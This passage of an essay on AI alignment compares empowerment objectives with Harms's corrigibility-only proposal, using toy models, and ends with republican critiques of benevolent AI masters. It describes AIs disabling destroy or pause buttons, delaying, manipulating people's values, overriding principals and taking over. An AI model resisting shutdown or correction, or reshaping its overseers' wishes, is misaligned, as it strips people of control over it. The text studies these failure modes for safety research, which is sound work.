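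Designers could also use the score without maximising it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's alternatives, an ordinary assistant works on its user's requests but may take an action only if it expects people's long-term power not to fall below its present level. This assistant has no reason to keep raising the score, so it has less reason to exploit the score's errors. It would still benefit from a model that overestimates what people can do whenever the limit blocked a task. It would also have to learn what its user wants, which goal-agnostic assistance was supposed to make unnecessary.

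## Options kept but never used: the proposal for a general intelligence

Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a list of human goals, which someone has to write or derive. Three years before their first paper, Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argued that a far-sighted artificial general intelligence (AGI) could work without one. An AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Readers debated the essay at length, and most of their objections concern people who want to use up an option rather than keep it.

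### Why distant aims look alike

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals pursue the same means. Someone who hopes to cure a disease in thirty years and someone who hopes to build a cathedral should both stay healthy, learn, earn money and win allies. Cannell argues that the more distant a goal is, the more its early steps resemble those of any other goal, and that all these steps amount to gaining power. An AI that made people as powerful as possible would therefore serve their long-term aims without having to learn them. He adds that human values change over time, so a detailed model of them would become less accurate the further ahead the AI planned.

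In the comments he gave the claim a formal shape:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\;\approx\; f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

$V(w_t)$ is how much a person values the state of the world at time $t$, and $P(w_t)$ is how much power she has in it. The function $f$ turns a score into a plan, and $\beta$ sets how much the future counts. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and planning for power should give nearly the same plan as planning for what she values.

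Cannell presents this as a consequence of known convergence theorems, but it is stronger than the result by Turner and colleagues described earlier. They showed that many objectives favour keeping options open, which can still lead to different plans. The limit also creates a problem. A perfectly patient saver whose money always earns interest has a reason every year to wait another year, so she never buys anything.

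### Four statements and a small difference

The essay's main argument is a list of four statements, of which Cannell says at least one must be true:

1. Instrumental convergence is false in realistic environments.
2. A drive towards approximate empowerment is of no use to an AGI.
3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

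He finds the first three implausible and so accepts the fourth. In his account, both machines predict possible futures and find the agents in each one. The selfish machine then scores its own position in that future, while the altruistic one scores other people's. He argues that any technical problem that stopped the altruistic machine from working would also stop the selfish one.

One reader replied, correctly as a matter of logic, that all four statements could be false. Even if a machine had an excellent model of other people and a useful measure of power, its designers might be unable to make it care about the right people. An altruistic machine needs a rule for who counts, how to add up their power and when a changed person is still the same person, whereas a selfish one has only one agent to identify. It would be good news if a selfish AGI didn't work, but not if an altruistic one worked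 and empowered the wrong agents.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a machine would have a clear enough idea of empowerment. He could not think how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He also worried about training. A person distressed by someone else's helplessness can help, but can also avoid thinking about it or stop regarding that person as someone who matters, and a trained machine might learn either of those responses instead. Cannell answered that he meant empowerment to be built in as the machine's objective, not learned from examples, but acknowledged that the machine would still have to compute it from a learned model of the world.

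Cannell accepts that if the two kinds of machine are so similar, people will find it hard to tell them apart. An altruistic AGI would first gather knowledge and resources for itself, because it needs them in order to help, and a selfish one would do and say the same things. He suggests testing systems in closed simulations and inspecting their internal workings. This difficulty matters for a *stable balance of power*, because people would have to let the machine become powerful before its behaviour showed which kind it was.

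### What the word "almost" leaves out

Charlie Steiner, another reader, objected that an AI which aims only to make him powerful would disregard what he wanted to use the power for. It would even oppose his using it, since that would leave him with less. Cannell largely agreed, saying that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value and always favours saving over spending. The "almost" in his title refers to the rest, which he would cover with a learned model of people's short-term wants. He thought such a model would be much easier to learn than one of their long-term values.

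Stephen Zhao, who had considered a research project on human empowerment, gave examples of people who deliberately restrict themselves, such as tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. He also cited the lunar-lander copilot that hovered when it should have landed. Cannell replied that the game was too short to show convergence. He argued that landing safely would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead of her on the ground. He described the submarine trip as an exchange of money for social standing, since the tourist comes home with a story to tell. He accepted an expensive meal eaten alone as one of the few cases of a pure loss of power.

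The division into short-term wants and long-term power doesn't fit the decisions that matter most. People who have a child or settle in one town for good give up options for decades, usually for the sake of the life that follows. A model of short-term wants would miss this, and a measure of long-term power would count it as a loss. Cannell concedes that an AGI serving a narrow set of specific people "may seek to end reproduction", though he expects this to be less of a problem if the AGI serves humanity in general. He also expects that people will eventually live as software, and thinks they won't need to reproduce then.

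A reader writing as JenniferRM asked what the machine would do if she decided, after five hundred good years, that she had lived long enough. Cannell said that a machine working solely for her empowerment would never want her to give up. He later argued that this was a strength, because any properly aligned AI would do the same. He gave the example of a contented man who comes to want to die because of a brain tumour. The man would have wanted the tumour prevented, and would probably accept a cure now. This is a good argument about a wish caused by treatable illness, but JenniferRM had described a considered decision at the end of a long life. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow assisted dying. People made those laws and can change them, but nobody could overrule a sufficiently powerful machine that refused to let someone die.

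Byrnes later made the general point that if a machine's objective is always for people to have power later, it never favours their using that power now, because there is always a later time. Cannell suggested a deadline. The machine would maximise people's power in, say, 2048, and its objective would not depend on what they did with it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem. But until the deadline the machine would still have a reason to stop people from using their power, and afterwards its objective would give it no reason to protect them.

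### The child and the fence

Most people are glad to have some safety measures that remove options, such as a fence at the top of the stairs, a limit on the sale of dangerous drugs or a shielded electrical socket. When a critic raised these as counterexamples, Cannell replied that injury and addiction remove far more options than the restrictions do, so a machine that looked far enough ahead would put up the fence.

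Suppose a small child can reach 16 places (4 bits) without the fence and 8 places (3 bits) with it. She needs the fence for two years of an eighty-year life, and a bad fall at the start would leave her with 0 bits for the rest of it. Adding up the bits for each year gives 318 with the fence and 320 without it if she never falls. The machine therefore puts up the fence if it estimates the chance of a fall to be above about 0.6 per cent. Cannell's reply works well here because the restriction is brief and the injury is permanent.

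However, empowerment takes a maximum over everything the child might do, and a child who always made the best choice would never fall. By that formula, the fence only takes options away. The critic concluded that the machine needs a model of human irrationality, which he considered most of the difficulty of making an AI safe. Cannell disagreed, saying that the machine should use its own superior model of the world and not the child's. But the machine would still need a model of how the child behaves, because even a perfect model of the staircase doesn't predict whether a particular child will run towards it.

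A machine that judges by its own model can also treat adults as it treats the child. If it is intelligent enough, a man who wants to climb a mountain or marry in haste may look to it much like a toddler near the stairs. Parents lose their authority when the child grows up, but the machine's advantage would probably keep growing. An adult who can do only what the machine chooses not to prevent is subject to *domination*, even if the machine is usually right about the danger.

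### People who want nothing but power

The machine could change people so that they no longer want to spend their power, instead of stopping them from spending it. Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but too many rivers lead to the ocean, where the water keeps no trace of where it began. He thought an AI that maximised his power would have reason to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake, and that it would do the same to a sadist, leaving the two of them alike.

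Byrnes asked how the formula distinguishes between two things an AI could do on Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday she gathers more resources herself. Cannell answered that an AGI cleverer than any human could earn the resources faster than a brainwashed person could, so it would have little reason to brainwash anyone. He also argued that the AGI has to preserve a person's identity, because otherwise that person would no longer exist to be empowered.

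The first answer covers changes that would make her more productive, but not changes that would stop her from giving things up, because however much the machine earns, she has more power if she keeps it. Cannell conceded that the machine might want to make people more patient, but called this a small change compared with turning them into something else. Steiner replied that the machine would treat identity as a constraint and look for the most power-seeking person who still passed whatever test it used for being the same person.

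### Adding people together

The essay has no settled method for combining many people's empowerment. Cannell considered empowering humanity as a whole, which he said might need "some approximate solution to social decision theory". He also wondered whether the machine could treat everyone as a single coordinated agent. He was open to including animals and even the dead.

Treating people as one agent hides how power is divided among them. If two people can each reach 4 places, the pair has 16 possible arrangements, or 4 bits. A pair in which one person can reach 16 places and the other is locked in a room also has 16, so the single-agent measure gives both pairs the same score. The measure also assumes that the two people cooperate, so it would count a car as available to both of them even if they regularly fought over it.

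*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives weaker people more weight, so its total does differ between the two arrangements, but it too leaves open who counts as a person.

### Power as what people would achieve

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, looked for a definition under which hoarding would not pay. He noted that an AI maximising human power, as Turner and colleagues define it, would never let people spend that power. Yet someone who can never spend her power doesn't really have any. He therefore proposed to measure power by what people would achieve if their goals were different. The definition can be written as

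$$\text{Power}_G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[\Pr(\text{she attains } g\mid \text{her goal is set to } g,\ \pi)\big]$$

$G$ is a range of possible goals with a probability for each, and $\pi$ is the AI's policy. The designer imagines giving a person each goal, estimates how often the person would achieve it under $\pi$, and averages the results over $G$. An AI that never let people spend would score badly, because they would fail whatever their goal was. To score well, an AI would have to balance letting people pursue their goals against keeping them from destroying themselves. Ngo hoped that this balance would not depend too much on the choice of $G$.

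Ngo had doubts about the imagined goals. In a world where people valued paperclips instead of love, anyone who knew a little about evolution would see that something was badly wrong. An AI in that world might realise that the situation was hypothetical and act differently, so its behaviour would reveal little about what it would do in ordinary life. If the designer instead intervenes from outside to change the person's goal partway through, the AI's best policy may be to wait for a sudden, inexplicable change and then work hard for the new goal. Ngo still thought the idea was promising, because regarding someone as an agent requires being able to imagine her pursuing a different goal.

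Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capability makes this kind of comparison inside the robot's model. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes the person's goal as varying from one calculation to the next while the robot's policy stays fixed and goal-agnostic. The robot has no separate rule for the hypothetical cases, so it can't behave well only in those cases. This leaves Ngo's doubt about whether anyone can predict how a person would act on a goal that no real person has.

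### A token for one of four goods

A woman has a token that she can exchange once, at a shop, for a piano, a bicycle, a telescope or a sewing machine. A robot holds the key to the shop. Once it unlocks the door, the door stays unlocked, and she makes her exchange the same day.

The robot scores her power on each of 30 days and adds up the scores. Each day's score is her chance of getting a good if she wanted it, averaged over the four goods. That chance falls by a tenth for each day she would have to wait. After the exchange she has one good out of four, so her score is 0.25 a day. The middle column excludes the robot's blocking, as if the door were always open, and the last column includes it.

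| What the robot does | Total, blocking left out | Total, blocking counted |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the door on day 1 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Unlocks it on day 14 | 18 | 11.7 |
| Never unlocks it | 30 | 0 |
| Unlocks it on day 1 and persuades her not to go in | 30 | 30 |

If the measure leaves out the blocking, the robot does best by never unlocking the door, because her unspent token appears to be worth four goods every day even though she can't get any of them. If the measure counts the blocking, never unlocking the door is the worst thing the robot can do. Ngo's change therefore removes the most obvious form of hoarding.

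It doesn't make the robot act promptly. Among the plans that end in an exchange, the best is to unlock the door on day 14, because a choice she will have soon scores higher than one she has already made. If she minded waiting less, and discounted the future by only 1 per cent a day, the robot would wait until the last day. The robot delays because it adds up her power over time. A robot that measured her power only once, on the first morning, would unlock the door at once, but would have no reason to look after her options later.

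The last row is Steiner's objection in a new form. The measure replaces whatever she wants with each of the four goods in turn, so the result is the same even though the robot has talked her out of wanting any of them. She would succeed if she tried, but she never tries. A commenter on Ngo's proposal made the same point about a superintelligence that could "mind-hack" people into valuing only power. Such people would still be able to choose otherwise, but they never would.

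Heitzig and Potham's objective also takes the robot's own behaviour into account and leaves the robot a reason to delay. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a robot that keeps asking for confirmation will still obey eventually.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms require every state to satisfy some possible goal, so holding the token must count as attaining something. That alone gives her 0 bits, and the prospect of the shop adds more. After the exchange she has one good and exactly 0 bits. Every day of waiting therefore scores higher than any day afterwards, so a robot that didn't discount the future would eventually unlock the door, but only on the last possible day. If it could also lock the door again as she reached for the handle, its score would give it no reason to let her in. She would need a binding promise from the robot, and Heitzig and Potham expect it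 to make such promises where it can.

They also mention a compromise between pure empowerment and goal inference, in which the robot gives more weight to goals it believes the person has. This would end the delay. If the robot sees her take the piano and concludes that she wanted it, her power stays at 1 after the exchange, and unlocking the door on day 1 scores the full 30. The compromise resembles Cannell's mixture of empowerment and learned values, except that the robot relies on learned values for lasting choices as well as passing ones. But the robot would again need to know what she wants, and it could now raise its score by persuading her to want whatever she already has.

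### The control panel of the universe

The commenter who raised mind-hacking also imagined an AI that gives a person "the control panel of the universe". She can in principle bring about anything, but she isn't clever enough to operate it, and nearly every combination of buttons produces more paperclips. One of Cannell's readers had described something similar, a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. She would have enormous influence but no idea how her actions affected the outcome.

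Cannell had noticed a version of this himself. Anyone could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters, so by a simple count of possible actions, everyone already has access to that money. He concluded that the machine must consider only the actions an agent could realistically work out. Ngo was not very worried either, because any sensible model of an agent has to allow for its limited intelligence.

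Heitzig and Potham designed individual power to count only what a person can attain with the information and abilities she has. Suppose a panel has 20 switches, and each of its million or so settings produces a different world. Her empowerment is 20 bits. If she can't tell the settings apart, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting whichever world she wants. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, her individual power is then −20 bits. A robot using this measure would not stop after giving her the panel, provided that its model of her abilities was accurate.

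The robot could then label the switches or teach her to use them. It could also keep the panel to itself and set the switches whenever she asked for something. If it always did as she asked, her individual power would rise from −20 bits to nearly 20, even though only the robot could operate the panel. Obeying her might also be much quicker than teaching her.

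## Whether an empowering AI would accept being paused, corrected or destroyed

A robot that operates a control panel for a person can do anything the panel allows, so it matters whether the person can stop it. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that raises human power to accept correction as a by-product of its objective, much as Ngo had hypothesised. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks designers should not rely on such a by-product, and would make being correctable by a chosen person the AI's only aim. Potham has worked on both proposals.

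### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham studied a small model in which one person has two buttons, one to pause a robot and one to destroy it. While the robot is running, it can enable or disable either button. At each step, the person has a fixed chance $p$ of pausing the robot and a fixed chance $q$ of destroying it, provided the relevant button is enabled. The robot can start again after being paused, but not after being destroyed.

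The person can attain $y$ goals while the robot is running and only $x < y$ without it. Each working button adds one goal, because it lets her bring about one more thing. Unlike the robots in the rest of the theory, this one always takes the best action, with no randomness.

Suppose the human has 3 bits of power (8 goals) with the robot and 1 bit (2 goals) without it. She pauses the robot 1 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it at each step. The robot's discount factor is 0.99, and the objective's other parameters are set to 1. At each step, the robot incurs a penalty of one divided by the number of goals she can attain, and it minimises the total.

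| Working buttons | Goals while running | Goals while paused | Goals after destruction | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – | – | 12.5 |
| Pause only | 9 | 3 | – | 11.3 |
| Pause and destroy | 10 | 4 | 2 | 30.0 |

The robot therefore leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A pause takes away a few of her goals for a short time, and the extra option outweighs that loss, but destruction permanently leaves her with two goals. The robot would leave both buttons working only if it put the chance of her using the destroy button below about 1 in 3,200 per step, or if an equally useful replacement arrived within three steps of its destruction.

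*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* states the general result: "for most parameter combinations" the robot disables the destroy button, and it allows pausing unless $p$, $q$ or the gap between $y$ and $x$ is too large. (Its proof calls $x$ and $y$ bits, but the algebra fits numbers of goals, which is how the first version defined them.)

### The robot's estimate of its own usefulness

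How large is too large? With the same parameters set to 1, the revised equations reduce to a simple condition for preferring a working pause button to no buttons at all:

$$\gamma p<\frac{x+1}{y\,(y-x)}$$

$\gamma$ is the robot's discount factor. Because $y$ appears twice in the denominator, the tolerable chance of a pause is roughly inversely proportional to the square of what the person can do with the robot's help. In the next table, the robot becomes more useful while the number of goals she can achieve without it stays at 2. The last column assumes that she never uses the pause button.

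| Her power with the robot | Allows pausing if the chance per step is below | Allows destruction if the chance per step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits (8 goals) | 1 in 16 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 4 bits (16 goals) | 1 in 74 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 6 bits (64 goals) | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 10 bits (1,024 goals) | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 52 million |

Whether the claim about "most parameter combinations" holds therefore depends on which combinations one considers. In the revised paper's numerical example, the person can attain 100 goals with the robot and 90 without it. Because the robot adds so little, it accepts being paused in up to about one step in 11. If she could attain only 10 goals alone, the limit would be about one step in 800.

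The first version also made the robot seem safer than the revised equations imply. For a person with 100 goals and a 1 per cent chance of each button press, it reported that the robot would disable both buttons only if she could attain about one goal or fewer without it. The revised equations raise that threshold to about 49 goals, so a robot that doubled the number of goals she could attain would be close to disabling its pause button.

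Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot which considers itself very empowering might disable its stop button. But $x$ and $y$ are the robot's own estimates, and the model contains no state in which the robot does harm. The probability of a press is also fixed, whatever the robot has been doing. People usually press a stop button because something has gone wrong, but in this model a press is not evidence of that. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would make the same calculation and disable the button just when she needed it. The objective is therefore not *stable under correction* when the error is in the robot's estimate of its own usefulness, and the problem gets worse as that estimate rises.

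### A robot that plans for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham's optional safeguard changes what the robot assumes about its future. In one version, the robot assumes a fixed chance at each step that it will break down and do nothing, either for a while or permanently. This gives it a reason to make people less dependent on it. In the illustration, if the robot taught the woman enough to attain 6 goals by herself instead of 2, it would accept up to a 44 per cent chance of being paused, rather than 6 per cent.

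The other version adds a chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupted. After that, the calculation reverses the sign of the power score, so the robot plans against a later self that tries to reduce people's power. The main advantage is that the designer sets the chance of corruption, so the robot can't lower it by judging itself trustworthy.

Neither paper works out how this affects the buttons, but a variant of the illustration gives an idea. Suppose there is only a destroy button, which the woman presses by mistake once in 1,000 steps. A corrupted robot would leave her with a single goal until she destroyed it at the next step. A robot that expects never to fail disables the button. If it has to assume a chance of corruption above about 1 in 2,500 per step, it leaves the button on. That is only about 4 per cent over the roughly 100 steps it looks ahead, so a fairly modest assumption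 is enough to keep the button working.

However, the variant assumes that a corrupted robot cannot disable the button. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot can disable it unless the person presses it first, and a robot trying to reduce her power would presumably disable it at once. The safeguard is much more useful if the button is out of the robot's reach. A sound robot would therefore have a reason to build such a button while it still could, which fits Heitzig and Potham's expectation that their robot will make binding commitments.

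### Correction as the only aim

Harms set out his alternative, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), in *0. CAST* (2024), the introduction to a series of essays. He thinks the prudent course is to stop research on more capable AI until safety science catches up. If people build an AGI anyway, he wants corrigibility to be its only target, rather than one goal among several as in current practice.

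He excludes other goals because they work against correction. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, he gave the example of an AI meant both to cure cancer and to be corrigible. The goal of curing cancer gives it a reason to resist being switched off. The button model supports his argument, since even a goal as benign as raising human power gives the robot a reason to disable the destroy button.

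*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to large language models. The AI would aim to help a designated principal understand, guide, change and stop it. It would accept shutdown or new goals without resistance, volunteer information about its own possible flaws, and ask before doing anything irreversible. Its survival would matter only because the principal needs a working tool, and a shutdown order would immediately override that reason.

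Their examples show how this differs from widening options. In one, the AI finds a refrigerator door open. It shuts the door, because food can be warmed later but spoiled food can't be restored, and tells the principal. An option-widening AI would probably do the same. In another, the principal orders the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, and it takes the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. That leaves more people with more to eat, but Potham and Harms class it as a failure because the AI put another aim ahead of the principal's control.

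### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms also tried to write the aim as a formula, beginning with a measure of the principal's power. He illustrated it with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80 points, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 per cent. Her dinner is worth 44.5 points to her on average.

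Harms finds how much of this is due to her orders by subtracting what she would get if someone with randomly chosen tastes gave the order. That is 13.3 points, the average of the three dishes, so her power is about 31. Her power rises to about 57 if the servants always bring what she orders.

If Alice's servants ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite dish, her power is zero on Harms's measure. She gets pizza every night, but nothing she does makes any difference. *Goal-attainment capability* would give these servants the highest score, since Alice would get whichever dish she wanted. Harms's measure requires the AI to respond to what the principal does, and correction depends on that responsiveness.

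The tastes in the calculation come from a fixed distribution that favours simple values, not from an estimate of what Alice is really like. Otherwise the AI could raise her measured power by making her values more random. But a fixed distribution doesn't stop it from changing her values for other reasons. Harms recognised that an AI maximising this measure would reshape her values completely if that made her more powerful. He therefore multiplied two quantities:

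$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

The first is how much the AI's policy $\pi$ raises the principal's power compared with $\pi_0$, the policy of doing nothing. The second compares her likely values $V$ under the two policies. It equals 1 if those values are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

### The dinner that is always ruined

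In a correction published in 2025, Harms reported that the measure of power rewards catastrophe. The fault lies in the subtraction. If the principal's action fully reveals some set of values, and the AI is strong enough to arrange the outcome as it likes, the formula becomes

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

$f$ is the AI's rule for choosing an outcome. Its first argument is the values the principal really has, and its second is the values her action expresses. These come from separate random draws in the first term, so they usually differ, but they are always the same in the second term. Both terms use $v$ to score the outcome.

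Suppose there are three dishes, each equally likely to be Alice's favourite. The favourite is worth 100 points, the others nothing, and a ruined dinner −100. An AI that serves whatever Alice orders scores 100 in the first term and 33 in the second, so her power is 67. Another AI serves her order when it conflicts with her real tastes and ruins the dinner when it matches them. This AI ruins a third of the dinners in the first term, which lowers that term to 33, and every dinner in the second, which lowers that term to −100. Alice's power is then 133, twice what it is with the obedient AI.

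Real people mostly order what they want, so the second AI would ruin nearly every dinner. Harms concluded that, on a larger scale, it would make itself incorrigible, take over the Earth and make the future as bad as possible by the standards of as many value systems as it could. He had written in the original essay that the subtracted term was somewhat worrying and needed more thought. None of the researchers who read the essay had pointed out the problem, though he adds that few had checked the mathematics.

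Removing the subtracted term would leave the average value of the outcome, which creates a different problem. If an order was ambiguous and gathering power would serve most of the values it might express, the AI might gather power until the principal clarified it. Harms kept the formalism only as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is the right target. Potham and Harms had included a formal metric among their possible training rewards, alongside methods that use written examples or feedback. Only those methods now have something definite to train on.

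### Changing the principal's mind

The second factor in Harms's formula also has faults, most of which he listed. Because it penalises any change in the principal's values, it would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with her. It would also stop the AI from protecting her against manipulation by other people, if she would have been manipulated without its help. Harms later added that the AI might even have to manipulate her on their behalf, to give her the values she would have had if it had done nothing.

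One reader objected that this undermines the main attraction of corrigibility, which is that designers need not understand human values first. To avoid manipulating someone's values, an AI has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which seems to require much of the same understanding. Harms agreed that the AI would need at least a rough model of human values, but argued that its designers need not supply a complete one in advance. He would train it on cautious, uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a narrow set of tasks, and train it to be passive outside those tasks. The reader doubted that the examples would reflect one consistent idea of manipulation. If they didn't, the AI's behaviour in new situations would depend partly on luck.

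This objection also applies to Heitzig and Potham, whose robot may gain by giving people false beliefs about one another. It is more serious for CAST, which depends entirely on the principal's orders. An AI that can shape what she wants to order could keep her from wanting to correct it, even if it would obey a correction.

Harms met a problem much like the one in the button model when he extended his measure over time. If the AI gives equal weight to the principal's power at every future moment, it may refuse to be shut down today because that would deprive her later selves of a powerful servant. It might also refuse to spend resources that she could want later. Harms tentatively proposed that the AI serve the principal as she is now and give much less weight to her past and future. This would also help in the button model, where lowering the robot's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raises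 the chance of destruction it will tolerate from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 315. But protecting people's future options is much of an empowering AI's purpose, and a robot that cares little about next year has little reason to protect anyone's options next year.

### Edited systems, successors and evidence

Neither argument shows what happens when the AI changes itself or helps build its replacement. The button model doesn't include edits to the robot's objective, but by the same reasoning the robot would resist an edit it expected to make it permanently less useful and welcome one it expected to improve it. It would judge a successor the same way, using its own model of human power, so any error in that model would pass to the successor.

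CAST at least addresses the principal's edits to the AI, which the AI should help carry out. Potham and Harms hypothesise that this could make corrigibility a self-reinforcing "attractor", because a slightly flawed AI would help its principal find the flaw, and each version would then be more corrigible than the last. They leave to later research whether an AI would stay corrigible as it improved itself.

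Harms's correction weakened this argument too. A small change to a system's code or parameters doesn't necessarily produce a small change in how corrigible it is. Improving it might require a different architecture, and a change that large could remove its corrigibility altogether. He also came to expect that developers would run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI was reliably corrigible. They could then find the remaining faults only by deploying it, which might be too late with an AGI.

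Almost nothing has been tested. Heitzig and Potham's one published experiment, with the key and the locked door, had no buttons. Potham and Harms describe a programme of experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, including tests of whether a model accepts shutdown and puts a new order ahead of an old one, but they report no results. When Wiblin interviewed Harms, there were no benchmarks or training runs for CAST, and no AI company was pursuing it. Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous", although he preferred it to the alternatives if development continued.

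### One principal or everyone

Suppose ten people each have 8 goals with the robot and 2 without it, and only one of them has a pause button. The button adds a goal for her, but a pause takes six goals from each of the others. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the robot leaves the button working only if it expects her to press it less than once in about 256 steps, compared with once in 16 when she is the only person. With a thousand people, the limit is once in about 27,000 steps. The more people the robot empowers, the more reason it has to overrule whoever holds the button for the sake of those who don't. Overruling her may be right if she is spiteful, but it is a disaster if she is the only one who has noticed that the robot is dangerous.

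A CAST system would stop when its principal told it to, however many other people relied on it, and it would obey her in other matters too. In one example from the training text that Potham and Harms propose, a principal asks for a pamphlet claiming that the Holocaust never happened. The AI refuses and offers accurate history, and the text marks this as a failure of corrigibility. An AI built to that standard would help a principal lock up her rivals. Heitzig and Potham's robot would normally refuse, because its formula gives so much weight to a person's last bit of choice.

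CAST therefore reduces the risk of *domination* by the machine but can increase the risk of domination by whoever commands it. Potham and Harms would manage this second risk with certified principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits on some harmful acts, whatever the principal orders. The technical limits are hard to reconcile with unconditional deference, since the AI would be enforcing somebody else's rules against its principal. Potham and Harms leave control by several principals, including democratic control, to later work.

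The two aims could also be combined in the assistant from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which serves its user but may not reduce people's long-term power. It would refuse to lock up the user's rivals. But if it estimated that people could reach 8 goals with it and only 2 without it, it would also have to refuse an order to shut down. The designer would have to exempt shutdown orders from the limit, and whoever could give those orders could then take the assistant away from everyone else.

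## Wide options under a benevolent master

Suppose the technical problems described so far were solved, so that an AI knew which options people can use, shared its help fairly and never took an option away without good reason. It could still remove every option it had created, and nobody could stop it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party, hold that people in this position are not free. Their objection concerns the *stable balance of power*, and it would apply even to an objective that was perfectly *stable under optimisation*.

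### The doors and the doorkeeper

Republicans define freedom as the absence of a master, even a kind one. They contrast it with two rival ideas, which *Digital Domination* (2025) takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles to what a person might do, and positive liberty is the self-mastery a person has when her reason governs her desires.

A standard example comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has enormous power over his wife Nora but denies her nothing, according to a Prospect review of a book by the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. Nora is free if freedom means that nobody interferes, but Pettit thinks she isn't, because she acts only with Torvald's permission.

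In a 2011 paper on the instability of freedom as non-interference, Pettit turned this intuition into an argument. Berlin had compared a person's choices to doors. On a view that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, a person is free if the door she pushes opens. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by losing the wish to leave. Since changing what he wants doesn't make the prisoner free, Berlin concluded that a person is free only if all the doors are open, including those she will never try.

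Pettit applied the same reasoning to Berlin's own view. A doorkeeper might be able to shut any of the doors but leave them open for people he likes. If open doors were enough for freedom, a person could become free by flattering him. Pettit found this as absurd as a prisoner freeing himself by learning to like his cell. IEET's *Freedom* summarises Pettit as concluding that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper. Freedom as non-interference is "unstable" because Berlin's reason for rejecting Hobbes's view applies equally to his own.

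Empowerment and individual power both satisfy Berlin's requirement, since they count options that a person has no wish to take. But neither measure includes a term for whoever controls whether those options stay open.

### Pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) asks what would be wrong with being pets if our owners were kind.

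Sparrow relies on Pettit's definition, by which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. A democratic government can tax its citizens without dominating them, provided they can contest the tax and remove the government. He calls such power "hostage to reason", meaning that the government must justify what it does and that citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop it.

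A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could easily justify itself. It could ask people what they want, listen to their debates and carry out their decisions, much as a civil service does. But Sparrow points out that the writers who worry most about superintelligence also expect it to defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Such an AI would carry out people's decisions only because it was disposed to. The same applies to an AI trained to accept correction, like the one Harms proposes, if it is powerful enough to refuse.

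Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to turn against people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but argues that people would still be subject to the AI's will, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for the AI to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence. He adds that fixed motives would also be dangerous, because the AI's idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

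An AI that will certainly never want to harm people differs very little from one that cannot want to. If its design completely rules out the desire, it is hard to say what power over people it still has. Sparrow's argument is much stronger as a practical claim that nobody could guarantee an AI will never want to harm people, and most researchers today would agree with him about that.

Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Pets work to please their owners, and he expects people to do the same with a superintelligence. Flattery would not influence an option-widening AI, but people would still have reason to perform for it. Heitzig and Potham's robot withholds dangerous things from anyone it expects to misuse them. A woman who wanted a motorcycle might therefore spend months acting more cautiously than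 she liked, so that the robot would not expect her to misuse it.

So for Sparrow, the number of options the AI provides makes no difference. He grants that people might in some circumstances be right to accept life as an AI's pets, but he would see that prospect as a threat. If AI research really might produce a superintelligence, he thinks people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

### Three doors in bits

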